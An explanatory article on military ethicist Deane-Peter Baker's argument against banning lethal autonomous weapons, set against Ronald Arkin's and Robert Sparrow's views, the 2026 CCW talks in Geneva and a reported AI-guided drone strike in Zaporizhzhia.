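# Deane-Peter Baker on whether autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm

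## Deane-Peter Baker and the debate over banning autonomous weapons

Deane-Peter Baker is a military ethicist at UNSW Canberra, the academic partner of the Australian Defence Force Academy. He argues that the ethical objections to lethal autonomous weapons, popularly called "killer robots", do not justify banning them. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Opponents fear that such weapons will kill civilians whom a human soldier would have spared. Some defenders expect the weapons to reduce civilian deaths, and if they are right, a ban could lead to more of them. Baker is closer to the defenders, though his own claims about civilians are more modest than many of theirs.

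### Baker's work

Baker worked on the ethics of soldiering before he turned to autonomous weapons. His university profile, UNSW's *Professor Deane Baker*, lists books on private military companies and on the moral gap between soldiers and the state they serve. Australia's Special Operations Command chose him to design its ethics training after the official Brereton report on alleged unlawful killings by Australian special forces in Afghanistan. From 2017 to 2019 he sat on the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a network of researchers who gave non-partisan guidance to national delegations at the UN. He also convened the Canberra Group, whose members wrote guiding principles for developing and using lethal autonomous weapons.

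Baker wrote two short essays while he was on the panel, and he notes in both that the views are his own. *Autonomous Weapons and the Epistemology of Targeting* (2018) compares autonomous weapons with weapons that armed forces already use, in order to answer critics who think that the user of an autonomous weapon knows too little about what it will hit. *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018), written three months later for the website The Strategy Bridge, takes up the objection that death by machine violates human dignity. Baker argues there that it would be odd to regulate war on the basis of a wrong that outsiders often could not detect, but he does not try to refute the objection itself.

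Baker's chapter "The Robot Dogs of War" (2021), in an academic volume on the law and ethics of robotic warfare, compares autonomous weapons with mercenaries, the proverbial dogs of war. He extended the comparison to weaponised animals in *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022), a 140-page book for students, policy makers and general readers. The book groups the objections to autonomous weapons under trust and reliability, control and accountability, and motives and dignity, and Baker concludes that even together they do not justify a ban. It has no chapter on civilian harm, which fits most naturally under reliability. This suggests that Baker is mainly answering objections to these weapons, and that the prospect of saving civilians is a secondary part of his case.

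Baker has since moved towards measuring how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. In 2024 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, awarded a team led by Baker a multi-million-dollar contract to help develop benchmarks for both.

### The legal terms

Baker uses the Harop, an Israeli drone, as an example of an autonomous weapon. In autonomous mode, it circles over an area until its sensors pick up radio emissions typical of an air-defence system, then homes in on the source and explodes. The operator chooses the area and the kind of target, but nobody chooses the particular radar or the moment of attack. The Harop can also fly with a human operator controlling the attack, in which case it is not an autonomous weapon in this sense. Neither is a Reaper drone whose pilot picks the target through its cameras, however far away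 the pilot sits.

International humanitarian law, which governs how wars may be fought, binds the people who use any weapon, autonomous or not. Under its rule of distinction, they may aim attacks only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. The rule can be hard to apply even when the target is an object. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes and helps develop this law, gives the example of a bus. An enemy may attack the bus while it carries troops, but not after it goes back to carrying ordinary passengers. A weapon that then strikes the bus because of its earlier use hits a civilian object.

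Civilians also die in attacks on lawful targets. The rule of proportionality prohibits such attacks when the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. A commander may be entitled to bomb a large ammunition depot even if a few people live nearby, but may not bring down a full apartment block to kill one sentry on its roof. There is no fixed ratio between civilian harm and military advantage, which is one reason to doubt that a machine could apply the rule unaided. It also means that two weapons could both comply with the rule and still kill very different numbers of civilians.

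Soldiers who are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture, are no longer lawful targets. A soldier can gain this protection in a second or two by dropping a rifle and raising both hands, while wearing the same uniform and standing in the same spot. A weapon could spare every civilian in a town and still kill soldiers who were trying to surrender, and a count of civilian deaths would not include them.

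### Two kinds of objection

Baker divides the objections to autonomous weapons into two groups, following a report the ICRC published in April 2018. Some objections are that the technology is too limited to be trusted to stay within law and ethics. The others are, in the ICRC's words, "independent of technological capability", so they would stand even if the machine never struck the wrong person. They include concerns that humans could no longer uphold their moral responsibility for a killing, about the dignity of the people killed, and that greater distance from the battlefield will make violence easier or less controlled.

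Baker says the ICRC concedes that objections based on the limits of technology rely on assumptions about machines that may not hold in the future. He adds that these objections also depend on where the weapon is used. It may never be possible to rely on an autonomous weapon to pick out individual fighters in a crowded city, but he finds it much easier to imagine one that complies with the law while defending a warship against incoming strike aircraft.

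The objection about civilian harm is also contingent, because the number of civilians a weapon kills depends on how often it mistakes them for targets, how big its warhead is, and where commanders send it, all of which can change. If trials found that a drone misidentified people half as often as the infantry it would replace, the objection that such drones cannot tell civilians from fighters would lose much of its force. Someone who thinks a machine should never kill a human being would still have no reason to change their mind, because that objection does not depend on error rates.

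The claim that autonomous weapons will save civilians is as contingent as the claim that they will kill more of them. Speaking to UNSW about his book, Baker attributed two arguments for autonomous weapons to "proponents". The first is that robots can take over "dull, dangerous and dirty" jobs, which would save soldiers but has no direct bearing on civilians. The second is that robots will be less prone to indiscriminate force because they do not get scared, angry or confused. Baker's own suggestion, in the targeting essay, is narrower. He writes that a well-designed autonomous weapon could let its users be more specific about what they attack than they can be with existing standoff weapons, which are launched from a distance and include artillery shells and torpedoes.

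The division is not quite clean, though. If distance from the battlefield makes governments readier to use force, civilians will die in attacks that would otherwise not have happened, even if targeting improves. The ICRC counts this among the objections that do not depend on technology, yet it is plainly about consequences, including consequences for civilians. Baker drew the line a little differently when he spoke to UNSW. He separated worries about consequences from the conviction that it is "simply fundamentally wrong" to let a machine choose to kill, which would put the objection about distance among the worries about consequences. The total harm over a war therefore depends on the number of attacks as well as on the technology and setting, which determine the harm in each attack.

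### What a ban could mean

People who argue about "a ban" may have quite different policies in mind, and the effects on civilians would differ with them.

A ban on all autonomous weapons would cover the Harop in autonomous mode and, depending on its wording, might also cover the Phalanx, a radar-guided cannon that the US Navy already uses. Baker expects armed forces to prefer machines that can run either autonomously or under remote control, so a total ban would often forbid one way of operating a machine while leaving the machine itself legal. He points out that an outside observer would find it difficult or impossible to tell which mode an operator had chosen. This matters for his dignity argument, and it would matter equally to an inspector checking compliance with a ban.

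A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would be much narrower. In its working paper, the ICRC proposed that states forbid any lethal autonomous weapon that is triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. This rule would forbid a drone that hunted for soldiers, but not a Harop that hunted for radars or a ship's gun that shot down missiles. Attacks on equipment could still kill people, such as a tank's crew, but the rule would not cover them because the weapon's target would be the tank.

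A moratorium would suspend development or use for a set time or until agreed conditions were met. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for one in 2013. A moratorium suits people who object only to the technology's limits, since it can end when the machines are good enough, but people who object on grounds of dignity have no reason to want it to end.

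Regulating the use of autonomous weapons leaves them legal but limits which targets commanders may use them against, over how large an area, for how long, in what situations and on what scale. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC asks states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. It explicitly denies wanting to ban them all.

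This makes it harder to tell how far Baker and the ICRC disagree than the word "ban" suggests. The conclusion of his 2022 book concerns a ban on lethal autonomous weapons as a class. Someone can accept that conclusion and still favour strict rules on use, and writing principles like the Canberra Group's would make little sense for someone who wanted no rules. Nor does the conclusion imply that an anti-personnel prohibition would be a mistake. Such a prohibition would not cover the examples that best support Baker's case in the 2018 essays, a drone that attacks radars and a system that protects a ship from aircraft.

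### The UN talks at the end of 2026

On 3 December 2026, the ICRC published *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, a renewed call for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Twelve days earlier, states had ended a conference in Geneva without a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

The conference was held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that states have already used to prohibit blinding lasers. Its members, now 128 states, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a few governments can hold up a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to write "elements of an instrument", but "without prejudging its nature". This let the experts work on the content of new rules while states put off deciding whether the rules would be binding.

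The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026, and on 5 September the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed on a text. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as a definition of these weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The text is non-binding, as The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports.

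The ICRC's August working paper describes the draft that delegates were considering that summer. The draft prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires. It called for human judgement and control, and for testing in realistic and variable conditions. It did not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The drafters had also removed a clause limiting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, but not a bus that soldiers happen to be using. The ICRC asked for both provisions but still thought the draft was good enough to start negotiations.

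States considered the matter at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, gives two accounts of the result that differ in tone. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the use of lethal autonomous weapons and called it a significant step forward. The news service Swissinfo reported a minimal consensus, with no specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. Both can be true, since states can draft an instrument without agreeing that it will be a treaty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, called the outcome disappointing.

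The United States was among the states that opposed the stronger mandate. Both the United States and Russia have argued that existing law is enough. This fits the pattern Baker described when his book came out, in which less developed states tended to favour a ban and technologically advanced powers were unenthusiastic.

It is hard to say how many governments want a ban. According to Swissinfo, nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons that can kill without a final human order to fire. But the campaigners' tally, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, counts support for a binding instrument, which could prohibit some of these weapons and only regulate the others.

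## Baker's case for judging autonomous weapons by the standards applied to other weapons

Baker opens his targeting essay by complaining that few people in the debate over autonomous weapons understand well how armed forces operate. He suspects that some participants are really challenging the right of armed forces to use force at all. He tests objections to autonomous weapons by applying them to weapons already in service and asking how many of those would also have to be given up.

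### The morally appropriate degree of control

Much of the debate is about "meaningful human control". In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Nathan Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, traces the phrase to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who wanted the British government to centre its rules on control over individual attacks. Baker finds the phrase unhelpful because it is unclear how "meaningless" control could be control. He prefers to ask about the Morally Appropriate Degree of Control (MADOC), which increases with a weapon's potential to cause unjustified harm and also depends on the context.

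He explains this with rifles. Many police officers now carry essentially the same rifle as soldiers, and its bullets do the same damage, but the police version usually cannot fire automatically. Automatic fire gives the shooter less control over where each round lands. Soldiers in combat can sometimes accept that loss and still meet the MADOC, but police officers almost never can.

The two parts of the definition overlap, because the unjustified harm a weapon can do depends largely on who is nearby. A burst of automatic fire is more dangerous in a shopping street than on a front line that civilians have left. Baker also gives no scale, so a commander can use MADOC to judge that one use of a weapon needs more control than another, but not how much control is enough. Two people could both accept MADOC and still disagree about a particular weapon.

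### Tone of voice and body language

Human Rights Watch (2016), which campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, argues that they would have great difficulty telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. It argues that better sensors would not be enough, because an attacker often has to judge a person's intentions from clues such as tone of voice, facial expression and body language.

Baker replies that very few of the people who attack targets in a modern war can pick up clues such as tone of voice and body language. An infantry soldier at a checkpoint sometimes can. A sniper is too far away to hear the target's voice, and the pilot of a Reaper drone, who watches through cameras, can pick up even less. The pilot of a fast jet who drops a 500-pound bomb on an insurgent command post has no access to these clues, yet Baker thinks she clearly meets the MADOC for her mission. Holding everyone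 to the standard that suits the checkpoint would rule out almost all standoff weapons. For more than a decade, television and films mostly showed counterinsurgency, and Baker blames them for persuading commentators that its constraints apply to every kind of war.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that every attacker must be able to read a target's intentions, but it is less convincing as a reason to think that no attacker needs to. In Baker's example, the pilot relies on intelligence that has already identified the building as a command post. Someone made a judgement about that particular building, perhaps after watching who came and went. The user of an autonomous weapon that searched for command posts by itself would have no such judgement to rely on. The sniper can also read a target's intentions better than the example suggests, because a telescopic sight can show raised hands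 even if the sniper cannot hear the target.

### Choosing a specific target

Baker's second reply deals with cases in which nobody has chosen the particular target. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) describes the user of an autonomous weapon as supplying a technical description of the target, or "signature", along with an area and a period of operation. The user does not decide to hit a particular armoured vehicle at a particular place and time. According to the report, it can therefore be argued that the user is not applying their intent to each attack. A person controlling a weapon might also hold fire even when a target matches the signature. Without that person, we may be able to explain that the match caused an attack but not be able to justify the attack.

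Baker agrees that this describes the Harop, which searches for radar emissions by itself, and asks, "But so what?" He compares it with the Mk 46, a homing torpedo that entered service in the early 1960s. In his example, a helicopter's weapons operator gets a fleeting sonar contact and launches the torpedo, which searches with its own sonar. She intends it to hit any enemy submarine it finds within its range and endurance, even if that isn't the one she first detected. Baker calls the Mk 46 essentially an underwater loitering munition, and says nobody has ever suggested that its users fail to apply their intent.

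His other comparison is with counter-battery fire, in which radar tracks incoming shells back to the guns that fired them. The artillery crew who fire back intend to hit the guns and any enemy soldiers, vehicles and equipment around them, without knowing exactly who will be there.

The torpedo is a better comparison than artillery, because the artillery crew know where and when their shells will land and the Harop's operator does not. The ICRC similarly contrasts loitering munitions with cruise missiles, which may fly a long way but are meant for a specific target at a specific time. It also distinguishes a ten-minute flight from two days of loitering, because much more can change in the area over two days. So a torpedo and a loitering munition could raise the same question about intent but leave their users with very different amounts of uncertainty.

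The torpedo also closely resembles the Harop, so much so that the ICRC (2016) had already listed certain torpedoes among weapons with some autonomy in selecting targets. This partly helps Baker, since navies have used such weapons for decades without much complaint about intent. But it means he is comparing one autonomous weapon with another, and a critic can reply that both need limits. Long use also doesn't show that a weapon is acceptable. Before most states banned anti-personnel mines, armies had laid them for decades without knowing who would step on them, and a defender of mines could have pointed out that they were already used and accepted.

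A better defence of the torpedo is that its operator has good reason to believe that anything it is likely to home in on is an enemy warship, and so a lawful target. She can then justify the attack without knowing which submarine the torpedo will sink. This answers much of the ICRC's worry about justification, but only when nearly everything that matches the weapon's target signature is a lawful target.

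### Adding targeting parameters

Baker suggests that autonomous weapons could allow more specific targeting than weapons that can only saturate an area with high explosive. A well-designed autonomous weapon, he writes, "potentially allows for the addition of further parameters" about what to hit within that area. He does not specify these parameters or estimate how many lives they would save.

Wood gives a fuller account of how this could work, though he is concerned with control rather than casualties. His example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to find its target. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users can make up for this by keeping it away from building sites and farmland, or by launching it at night, when farmers are asleep but enemy tanks are still out. They can also limit its range, have it switch itself off after an hour,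 or give it a warhead too small to bring down a building. Each restriction rules out some ways the weapon could hit the wrong thing. Wood assumes throughout that the users are acting in good faith.

Suppose enemy guns stand in an orchard beside an occupied farmhouse. A barrage across the orchard might well hit the farmhouse. An autonomous weapon that could attack only objects with the shape and heat of a gun, inside the orchard and within the next ten minutes, might leave it standing. But the weapon would have no obvious advantage over guided shells that a person had aimed at each gun. Baker's claim is therefore strongest when the alternative is to shell the whole area. Even then, a commander who trusted the weapon's limits might attack guns that he would otherwise have left alone because of the farmhouse.

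### War dogs and mercenaries

By 2022 Baker was comparing autonomous weapons with living fighters as well as other munitions. He begins the book with animals because he thinks comparisons with the Terminator mislead people about machines that may run on fairly ordinary algorithms. Special forces use "combat assault dogs", which carry cameras into buildings and attack anyone they find who is armed. The dog usually helps the soldiers kill rather than killing anyone itself, and Baker suggests thinking of it as part of a lethal combat system. He knew of no published objection to using dogs as weapons, apart from concern for the dogs themselves, though he adds that there may still be ethical issues.

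On one reading of Machiavelli, mercenaries lack the killer instinct and cannot be trusted with political power. Baker answers that a fighter who fails when it matters is ineffective rather than immoral, and that national armies are at least as tempted to seize power. As in the targeting essay, he asks whether the supposed fault is unique to the distrusted fighter, and finds that soldiers whom everyone accepts share it. *The Robot Dogs of War* (2021) concludes from both comparisons that some of the most common objections to autonomous weapons are overstated, misguided or dependent on outside circumstances.

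The comparison with combat dogs is more useful on reliability. A handler cannot inspect a dog's reasoning, and some people distrust weapons that use artificial intelligence for much the same reason. Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, points out that combat dogs and human soldiers are both opaque in this way but can be highly reliable. If so, opacity alone is a poor reason to reject a weapon, which should be judged by how it performs in training and use.

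But the comparison with dogs is limited, because a dog goes into one building with its handler close behind, and the soldiers usually decide whether anyone dies. Dogs also attack people because they are armed, and being armed is a poor sign that someone is a combatant in a town where shopkeepers keep guns. Baker's chapter describes an American plan in the Second World War to drop bats carrying small firebombs over Japanese cities, where they would roost in attics and start fires. Some of the bats escaped and burned down a hangar and a general's car at a US base. Nobody could have chosen which houses the bats settled in, which would have been a good reason to reject them under a standard like MADOC.

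### The argument as numbered premises

Baker does not set out his case in numbered steps. The version below marks which steps he asserts, which one he reports from others, and which are reconstructed to connect them.

1. The control a weapon requires rises with its potential for unjustified harm and varies with context. (Asserted)
2. The users of many standoff weapons cannot read a target's voice or body language, and some do not know which particular target they will hit. (Asserted)
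3. These weapons are rightly accepted in the contexts where armed forces use them. (Reconstructed; Baker asserts it directly of the jet pilot.)
4. We cannot hold autonomous weapons to standards of knowledge that do not apply to weapons already used and accepted. (Asserted)
5. So a user's ignorance of the exact target is not enough to condemn an autonomous weapon, if an accepted weapon would leave its user equally ignorant in the same context. (Reconstructed)
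6. A well-designed autonomous weapon could let its user be more specific than existing standoff weapons allow. (Asserted)
7. Machines do not get scared, angry or confused, so they will be less prone to indiscriminate force. (Reported, in his remarks to UNSW)
8. More specific targeting, or steadier behaviour under fire, would mean that fewer civilians die. (Reconstructed)
9. So replacing some existing weapons or soldiers with autonomous weapons would spare civilians. (Reconstructed)

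The targeting essay does not rely on the claim about fear and anger, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin has developed at much greater length.

The first five steps are an argument for equal treatment, and someone could accept them all without expecting autonomous weapons to save any civilians. They also leave open how to treat weapons equally. If it is inconsistent to demand more knowledge from the user of a Harop than from an artillery crew, states could fix this by demanding more from the artillery crew. The last four steps concern civilian deaths, and the eighth is the weakest of them because an attacker can specify a target perfectly and still kill civilians nearby.

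### From the open sea to the city

There are few civilians near a submerged submarine and many in a city. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains why this matters for targeting as well as for the size of the blast. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one that targets utility trucks taken over by soldiers could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

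The ICRC adds that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons, other than mines, only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. They use most of these weapons where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, and a human operator almost always supervises. The Harop and the Mk 46 are also meant for military objects of this kind. Their acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a weapon that targets people or ordinary vehicles in a town would be acceptable.

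In his 2024 paper, Wood describes anti-radiation missiles, which attack radars. They generally lock on to the strongest radio source in their field of search and cannot distinguish civilian transmitters from military ones, so where both are present, they will sometimes hit a civilian one. Wood blames the people who fired the missile in such a place rather than calling it unreliable, since it does exactly what anyone who understood it would expect.

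Wood argues more broadly that no weapon has a single level of reliability. A rifle may almost never jam in a laboratory, but jam more often in a swamp and most often in a sandy desert, where a marine who keeps sand out of it will get better results than a novice. Wood therefore asks whether a weapon is reliable for a given task, in a given place, with a given user. He uses this argument against critics who call autonomous weapons unreliable in general. By the same reasoning, defenders of these weapons cannot infer that one will be reliable in a city because a similar one has worked at sea.

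Baker can reply that MADOC has varied with context from the start, so he is not changing his standard to meet the objection. A weapon that meets the standard in the deep ocean may fail it in a city, just as automatic fire may be acceptable in battle but not from a police officer.

If the required control depends on context, however, the torpedo shows only that autonomous targeting is acceptable in places like the open sea, and each new setting needs its own argument. This view also brings Baker close to some critics. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, also doubt that one level of human control suits every weapon. They allow that milder control may be enough for certain defensive systems and for weapons in very limited environments, but object especially to unrestrained autonomy among civilians. They and Baker could agree about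 the submarine and the crowded market, and disagree mainly about the cases in between.

One such case is a trench that only soldiers occupy. Wood suggests that a fully autonomous system could clear it within a narrow time window, since an army may shell the same trench without any further judgement about the people inside. The ICRC would object that a machine unable to recognise surrender might leave no survivors, and that using such machines at scale could break the rule against denying quarter. Artillery shells cannot recognise surrender either, so by Baker's standard the machine looks no worse than shelling. But it could look much worse if it replaced infantry, who can take prisoners.

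The same problem arises with civilians in a city. An autonomous weapon might kill fewer of them than a 500-pound bomb but more than a careful patrol. The relevant comparison is with how well soldiers, pilots and gunners distinguish targets and limit harm in practice, and Baker's essay gives no figures for that.

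## Ronald Arkin's claim that robots could spare more civilians, and the evidence

Baker's targeting essay mostly compares autonomous weapons with other weapons, while Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, compares them with soldiers. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin argues that robots may eventually follow the laws of war better than people do, and that fewer civilians would die as a result. He starts from the view that people have a dismal record in battle, which neither law nor training has corrected.

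### Arkin's six reasons

A robot does not have to protect itself. When a car speeds towards a checkpoint, a soldier who waits to find out whether the driver is just lost may be killed, but a commander can let a robot wait and accept losing it. Arkin also expects robots to carry sensors that are better than human eyes and ears, such as radar that penetrates walls. Designers can leave out the fear and anger that push soldiers towards crimes.

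Arkin also points to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already believe. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an attacking fighter, and some reported that it was descending towards the ship when the ship's instruments showed it climbing. Arkin thinks a robot need not make this mistake. He also expects computers to combine reports from many sensors and intelligence sources before firing, far faster than a person could. He adds that a robot working alongside soldiers could record and report what they did, and that its presence alone might make them behave better.

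Several of these reasons support robots in general more than autonomous weapons. An unarmed robot could monitor soldiers, and better sensors could inform a human decision. An operator can wait just as safely with a remotely controlled robot as with an autonomous one. Arkin notes that abuses with Predator and Reaper drones happened with human operators directly in charge, so putting the operator out of danger is evidently not enough to prevent them. His case for taking the decision away from the operator therefore depends mostly on his points about emotion, fixed beliefs and speed.

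### The ethical governor

Arkin proposed to make robots obey the law with an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against coded rules and blocks any attack that breaks one. The rules would come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If the robot's targeting software selected a vehicle beside a hospital, for example, a rule protecting the hospital could stop the attack.

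Arkin's laboratory built a prototype and tested it in simulation. He calls the work "baby-steps" and says it is not ready for the field. A simulation can show that the software applies its rules when it has the right facts about a scene. It is much weaker evidence that a real robot would get those facts right, and a rule against shooting civilians does not protect a civilian misidentified as a fighter.

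Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who supports a ban, objects in *Robots and respect* (2016) that the governor treats ethics as a set of clear rules with a clear order of priority, whereas moral judgement depends on understanding what an action means. To tell murder from lawful killing, a machine would have to apply concepts such as intention and legitimacy. Arkin can reply that a robot does not need all of a human's moral faculties to do better than soldiers on a narrow mission. This seems right within limits, because software can enforce a rule against firing near a marked building without any concept of murder.

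Arkin also suggested that a human operator could monitor the robot's reasoning and step in. Sparrow answers that this would sacrifice speed and the ability to fight without a radio link, two of the main military reasons for wanting autonomy. Other writers propose that the robot request help only in difficult cases, but Sparrow doubts that a machine with poor ethical judgement could recognise which cases are difficult. Designers could partly address this by making the weapon hold fire whenever its confidence in an identification fell below a threshold, but this would not catch wrong identifications made with high confidence.

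### Where Arkin and Baker differ

Arkin says that robots will outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations that engineers have designed them for. In his side of a later printed debate, Communications of the ACM's *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, he suggests narrow missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. He wants robots to fight alongside soldiers rather than replace them. He also wants them used in high-intensity wars between states rather than in counterinsurgencies, so that they meet few civilians.

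This last limit weakens his case more than he acknowledges. Robots could save the most civilian lives in wars where soldiers and civilians mix, but he would keep them out of those wars. Clearing rooms is an odd choice of task for the same reason, since civilians may be hiding inside.

Arkin makes a bolder prediction than Baker. He thinks that if robots came to obey the law better than soldiers, there might be a moral duty to use them, and he compares this with Human Rights Watch's position that armies fighting in cities should use precision-guided munitions. Baker's answer to the objections to autonomous weapons requires only that an autonomous weapon do no worse than weapons people already accept in the same setting.

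Arkin nevertheless supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, and says he would not oppose a ban if robots proved unable to reduce civilian casualties. Baker argues against a ban without waiting for evidence that autonomous weapons would save lives.

If no robot ever matched a good infantry patrol at telling farmers from fighters, Arkin's prediction would be false and the duty he infers would not exist. Baker's comparison would still hold wherever the accepted alternative was an artillery barrage, because gunners cannot tell farmers from fighters either. The lack of any field test of the ethical governor also matters to Arkin's argument but hardly at all to Baker's, which does not rely on one.

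Other doubts apply to both Arkin's and Baker's arguments. An autonomous weapon that strayed outside its area, or hit things its users could not have foreseen, might harm more civilians than either a soldier or the shell it replaced. Baker's suggestion that autonomous weapons could allow more specific targeting is also a prediction that needs evidence. It is easier to fulfil than Arkin's because Baker compares these weapons with high explosive spread over an area, while Arkin compares them with a person who can look before shooting.

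### How well soldiers behave

Arkin's best-known evidence about soldiers is an anonymous survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines that the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team carried out in Iraq in 2006. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved to be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% of each group agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. About one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the Marines said they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant.

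The survey supports Arkin's point about anger, since troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians. Sparrow doubts that human conduct is the right benchmark, but finds Arkin's argument that soldiers often behave badly persuasive.

But the survey measured soldiers' attitudes and the misconduct they admitted to, not how often they shot the wrong person. A robot that never mistreated a prisoner could still mistake more civilians for fighters than the soldiers did. The soldiers were also fighting a counterinsurgency, the kind of war for which Arkin does not recommend these robots, so their answers are a poor guide to how soldiers would behave on the missions he has in mind.

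Many civilians die in attacks where no one acted out of anger. On 28 February 2026, in the opening hours of the American and Israeli operation against Iran, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 156 people, most of them children. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, reports that an American inquiry traced the strike to old data, which still marked the school as part of a military compound next door, although the two had been separate for years. An autonomous weapon using the same data would have had the same wrong target, even without human emotions.

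Arkin proposes weapons that can decide when not to fire, such as a cruise missile that takes account of what it detects on arrival. At Minab, such a missile might have corrected the planners' mistake if it had been able to recognise a playground full of children and been programmed to turn away. It would have to do more than match a building to its coordinates, and commanders would have to accept that false alarms would stop some attacks on real military targets.

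### Sparrow's doubts about telling targets apart

Sparrow first doubts that autonomous weapons could perceive their surroundings well enough. To do the work of a Reaper over Afghanistan, a weapon would need to tell a person carrying a rifle from one carrying a metal tube or a folded umbrella. It would also have to find and count the unarmed people nearby, including children, because whether an attack is proportionate depends on how many of them it is likely to kill. It would have to do all this while moving, in poor light and from unfamiliar angles.

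Recognising every rifle would not enable a machine to identify combatants. Sparrow points out that in many places men carry weapons as a matter of honour. A disused tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on, and armed peacekeepers may be working near the enemy. To judge proportionality, an attacker must also know what the attack would achieve and whether there is a less harmful way to achieve it.

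He finds it just as hard to see how a machine could recognise people who are *hors de combat*. Armies might agree on a "surrender beacon" that soldiers could switch on, but an unconscious soldier could not do so, and a computer might not distinguish him from a soldier lying in ambush. A warship with a hole below the waterline may need its whole crew to keep it afloat, yet have the same radar and infrared profile as one that can still fight.

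The first of these doubts is now weaker. Sparrow called it notoriously difficult for computers to identify objects reliably in cluttered surroundings, but small drones now do a version of this in combat. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation into Russian drones, notes that machine vision is already in large-scale use for the last stage of an attack, when it locks on to a target that an operator has chosen. Choosing the target is harder than following it, but the basic task of picking out an object from a moving camera no longer looks like the obstacle it was in 2016.

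Sparrow also found it difficult to imagine a computer making judgements about military advantage without human-level general intelligence. Given an account of a planned attack, general-purpose AI models can now identify who is protected and produce detailed arguments about proportionality, so abstract reasoning is no longer the barrier he thought it was. But the largest models run in data centres, and a drone whose radio link is jammed cannot use one. Reasoning also cannot supply facts that the sensors missed. If the wounded soldier and the one in ambush look identical from the air, a more capable model may still be unable to tell them apart, even if it can better explain why.

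Sparrow still concedes a lot to Arkin. Anti-submarine warfare involves few civilian objects, and military systems are fairly easy to tell from civilian ones in air combat, attacks on air defences and fire against enemy artillery. Tanks also have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. He writes that the claim that autonomous weapons could never distinguish targets reliably in these settings "simply looks false", and that they might even do it better than people. Baker draws his examples from similar settings. Sparrow expected the problems with distinguishing targets to last for the foreseeable future in fighting against insurgents or infantry in cities.

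### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded by a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Шподарева (2026), in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*, reported that evening's official count of two dead and nine injured, among them an eight-year-old boy. The regional governor said that a drone had hit the station's grounds, and the account did not mention AI.

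The New York Times reported seven weeks later, on 24 August, that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. By then the death toll had risen to three. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

The evidence that the drone was autonomous comes mainly from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and investigators. According to Meduza's summary, the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Drones of this type that hit the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found that they contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. Its data included terrain images for navigation and code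 showing what kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack. An operator apparently programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software would look for a target such as a propane tank.

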